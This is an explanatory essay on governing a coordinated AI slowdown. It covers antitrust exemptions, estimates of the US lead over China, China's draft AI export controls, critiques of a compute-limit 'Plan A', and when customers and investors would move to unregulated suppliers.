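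In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). AI companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration accused them of trying to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and prefer structured safety talks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough or companies needed clearer guidance.

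The narrow exemption looks easier to justify, because companies can warn each other about a dangerous behaviour without agreeing on how much to sell. A broad exemption would let the leading companies choose the pace, and they would profit from a slow one if it kept prices high. If a government imposed a compute limit by law, companies could follow it without agreeing on anything, so they would need much less protection. They would still have to be careful not to discuss prices or customers in meetings about how to carry it out.

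### The American lead over China

A compute limit in one country can't directly slow developers elsewhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capability, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers would have less American work to copy.

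These estimates imply that China would advance at roughly half its present speed without American help. Suppose the US lead is six months, China now advances as fast as the US, and half of China's progress comes from copying and slows in proportion to American progress. If the US halved its speed, China would advance at three-quarters of its present rate and gain three months a year, so the lead would last two years. If China didn't slow, the lead would last one year. The argument that a slowdown also slows those who copy is therefore important, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying.

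The group thinks that slowing down at home could gain at most about a year, and that the US could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to build a very powerful model, China might steal it soon afterwards. The group thinks the US might end up with a larger lead if it slowed development and spent the time on security.

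This reasoning counts against publishing American research unless China does the same. Publication would undercut the slowdown's aim of giving Chinese developers less to copy. The AI Futures Project accepts this and recommends that, if only the United States slows down, the duty to publish should cover only safety research. It notes that the right choice depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

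Anthropic wants the US to have a much larger lead first. In May it argued that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened chip controls, disrupted distillation and helped democracies adopt AI faster. It cited an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also argues that a close race would pressure companies in both countries to skip safety work, and that a large lead would give the US more influence in safety negotiations with China.

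The US lead is currently estimated at four to eight months, and Anthropic hopes its policies would extend it to 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose costs those policies would raise. But a longer lead would make a slowdown easier to sustain. Under the same assumptions as before, a 12-month lead would last four years if the US halved its speed.

A domestic compute limit would reduce that advantage. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the US with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If American developers could use only 5% of their compute to improve capabilities and Chinese developers used half of theirs, the two countries would have nearly equal research compute. The US would still have far more chips for serving customers, as well as its existing models and methods.

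### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict what its developers send abroad. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work.

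Under the draft, foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft covers companies that transfer restricted technology abroad or deploy it on foreign servers. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, reports that a social media account linked to state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

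The public consultation closed on 15 November. If the final rules resemble the draft, Chinese developers will remain a real alternative for foreign customers, but only with the Chinese government's permission. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A customer that switched to a Chinese supplier to avoid American limits could therefore have its access limited again later.

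### Who would decide what companies may do

Plan A would avoid unregulated Chinese rivals by having both governments apply the same limits. Each could also destroy much of the other's computing power if the deal collapsed, but it would lose its own. But as a critic complains in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan gives the two governments no procedure for deciding what to allow.

In the plan's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job, and the research logs make this public. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. The critic argues that an international agreement should replace such contests with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling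 disputes is meant to do. Otherwise, countries might refuse to sign, since they could lose much of their economy if a negotiation failed. The critic also doubts that both countries would accept any particular procedure.

One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design. The author said governments that see the same research and settle disputes case by case would still do better than they do now. That may be true of the risk from AI, but settling disputes this way would leave companies very uncertain. The Chinese company in the example would lose its investment because of a negotiation it couldn't control. Its American rivals, behind in continual learning, would have a commercial reason to call it dangerous. Companies have more to gain from lobbying when the procedure is less clear.

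Séb Krier, who works for an AI laboratory, compares Plan A to the worst kinds of central planning, because a small elite would cap the world's compute and decide which research to allow. He thinks societies learn better by trial and error, and warns that governments could use the plan's monitoring equipment for repression. He also disputes the claim that a capability ceiling would spread AI more widely, likening it to calling rent control a housing policy.

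*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that private companies would still develop and sell AI, and that regulators would ban only the most dangerous research. It argues that the slowdown would give everyone about ten more years for trial and error, with the evidence made public. It also expects more companies and countries to have advanced AI, which would make power less concentrated. Governments, it says, can already see inside data centres and block the release of a model. One reader replied that such steps cost a president political support and might fail in court.

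Krier is right that the plan would give officials several very valuable decisions, including the total number of permits, the height of the ceiling and the list of banned methods. Central planning is still a poor description of a system in which companies choose their own products and can trade compute permits. Public evidence would help outsiders challenge a bad decision, but it wouldn't stop companies from trying to influence officials before they made it. In the comments, one author conceded that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a genuine downside for anyone who expects them to do it badly.

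### When customers and investors would leave

Customers would move to an unregulated supplier once the saving exceeded the loss of quality plus the cost of switching. Suppose a foreign supplier charges 20, its model is worth 15 less to a customer than the regulated one, and switching costs 5. The customer stays as long as the regulated model costs less than 40, so a cap that raised its price from 30 to 50 would drive the customer away. An inference floor would be less likely to drive customers away at first, because it adds serving capacity and lowers prices. The risk would come later, if foreign models kept improving and regulated ones did not.

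Some customers would be unable to stay with the leading developers. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to the best models to become scarce even without a compute limit, because of security concerns, expensive computing and government control. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to a small group of mostly American companies when it announced the model in April 2026. Leicht suggests that the US might eventually give American firms first claim on the output of American models. A European company that couldn't get the best model would have good reason to accept one several months behind.

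Chinese developers would struggle to serve all these customers from their own data centres because they have too few chips. Open-weight models avoid this problem, since customers can run them on their own chips or on chips rented from a cloud company. If a government limited only the chips that frontier developers use, cloud companies could use the remaining chips to run Chinese open-weight models for customers in the same country. The limit would then move business to those models without reducing the total amount of AI in use. To prevent this, the government would have to count the chips running any advanced model toward the limit, whoever made the model.

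Investors would look at where the limit applied. If it covered data centres in the US, companies could build the next ones in another country. If it covered every company headquartered in the US, as American chip controls cover companies headquartered in China, a company could avoid it only by moving its headquarters abroad. It would still need advanced chips, as would a new developer that started abroad. American companies design most of these chips, so the US could refuse to supply them.

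A government can also require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell in its market. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios noted that the US had no detailed standards yet. If foreign companies had to follow the same limits to sell in the US, a developer that moved abroad to escape them could sell only in other countries. Investors might accept losing American customers if they expected the limits to be strict and permanent. If the limits lasted only a year or so, a new data centre abroad might not be ready before they ended.
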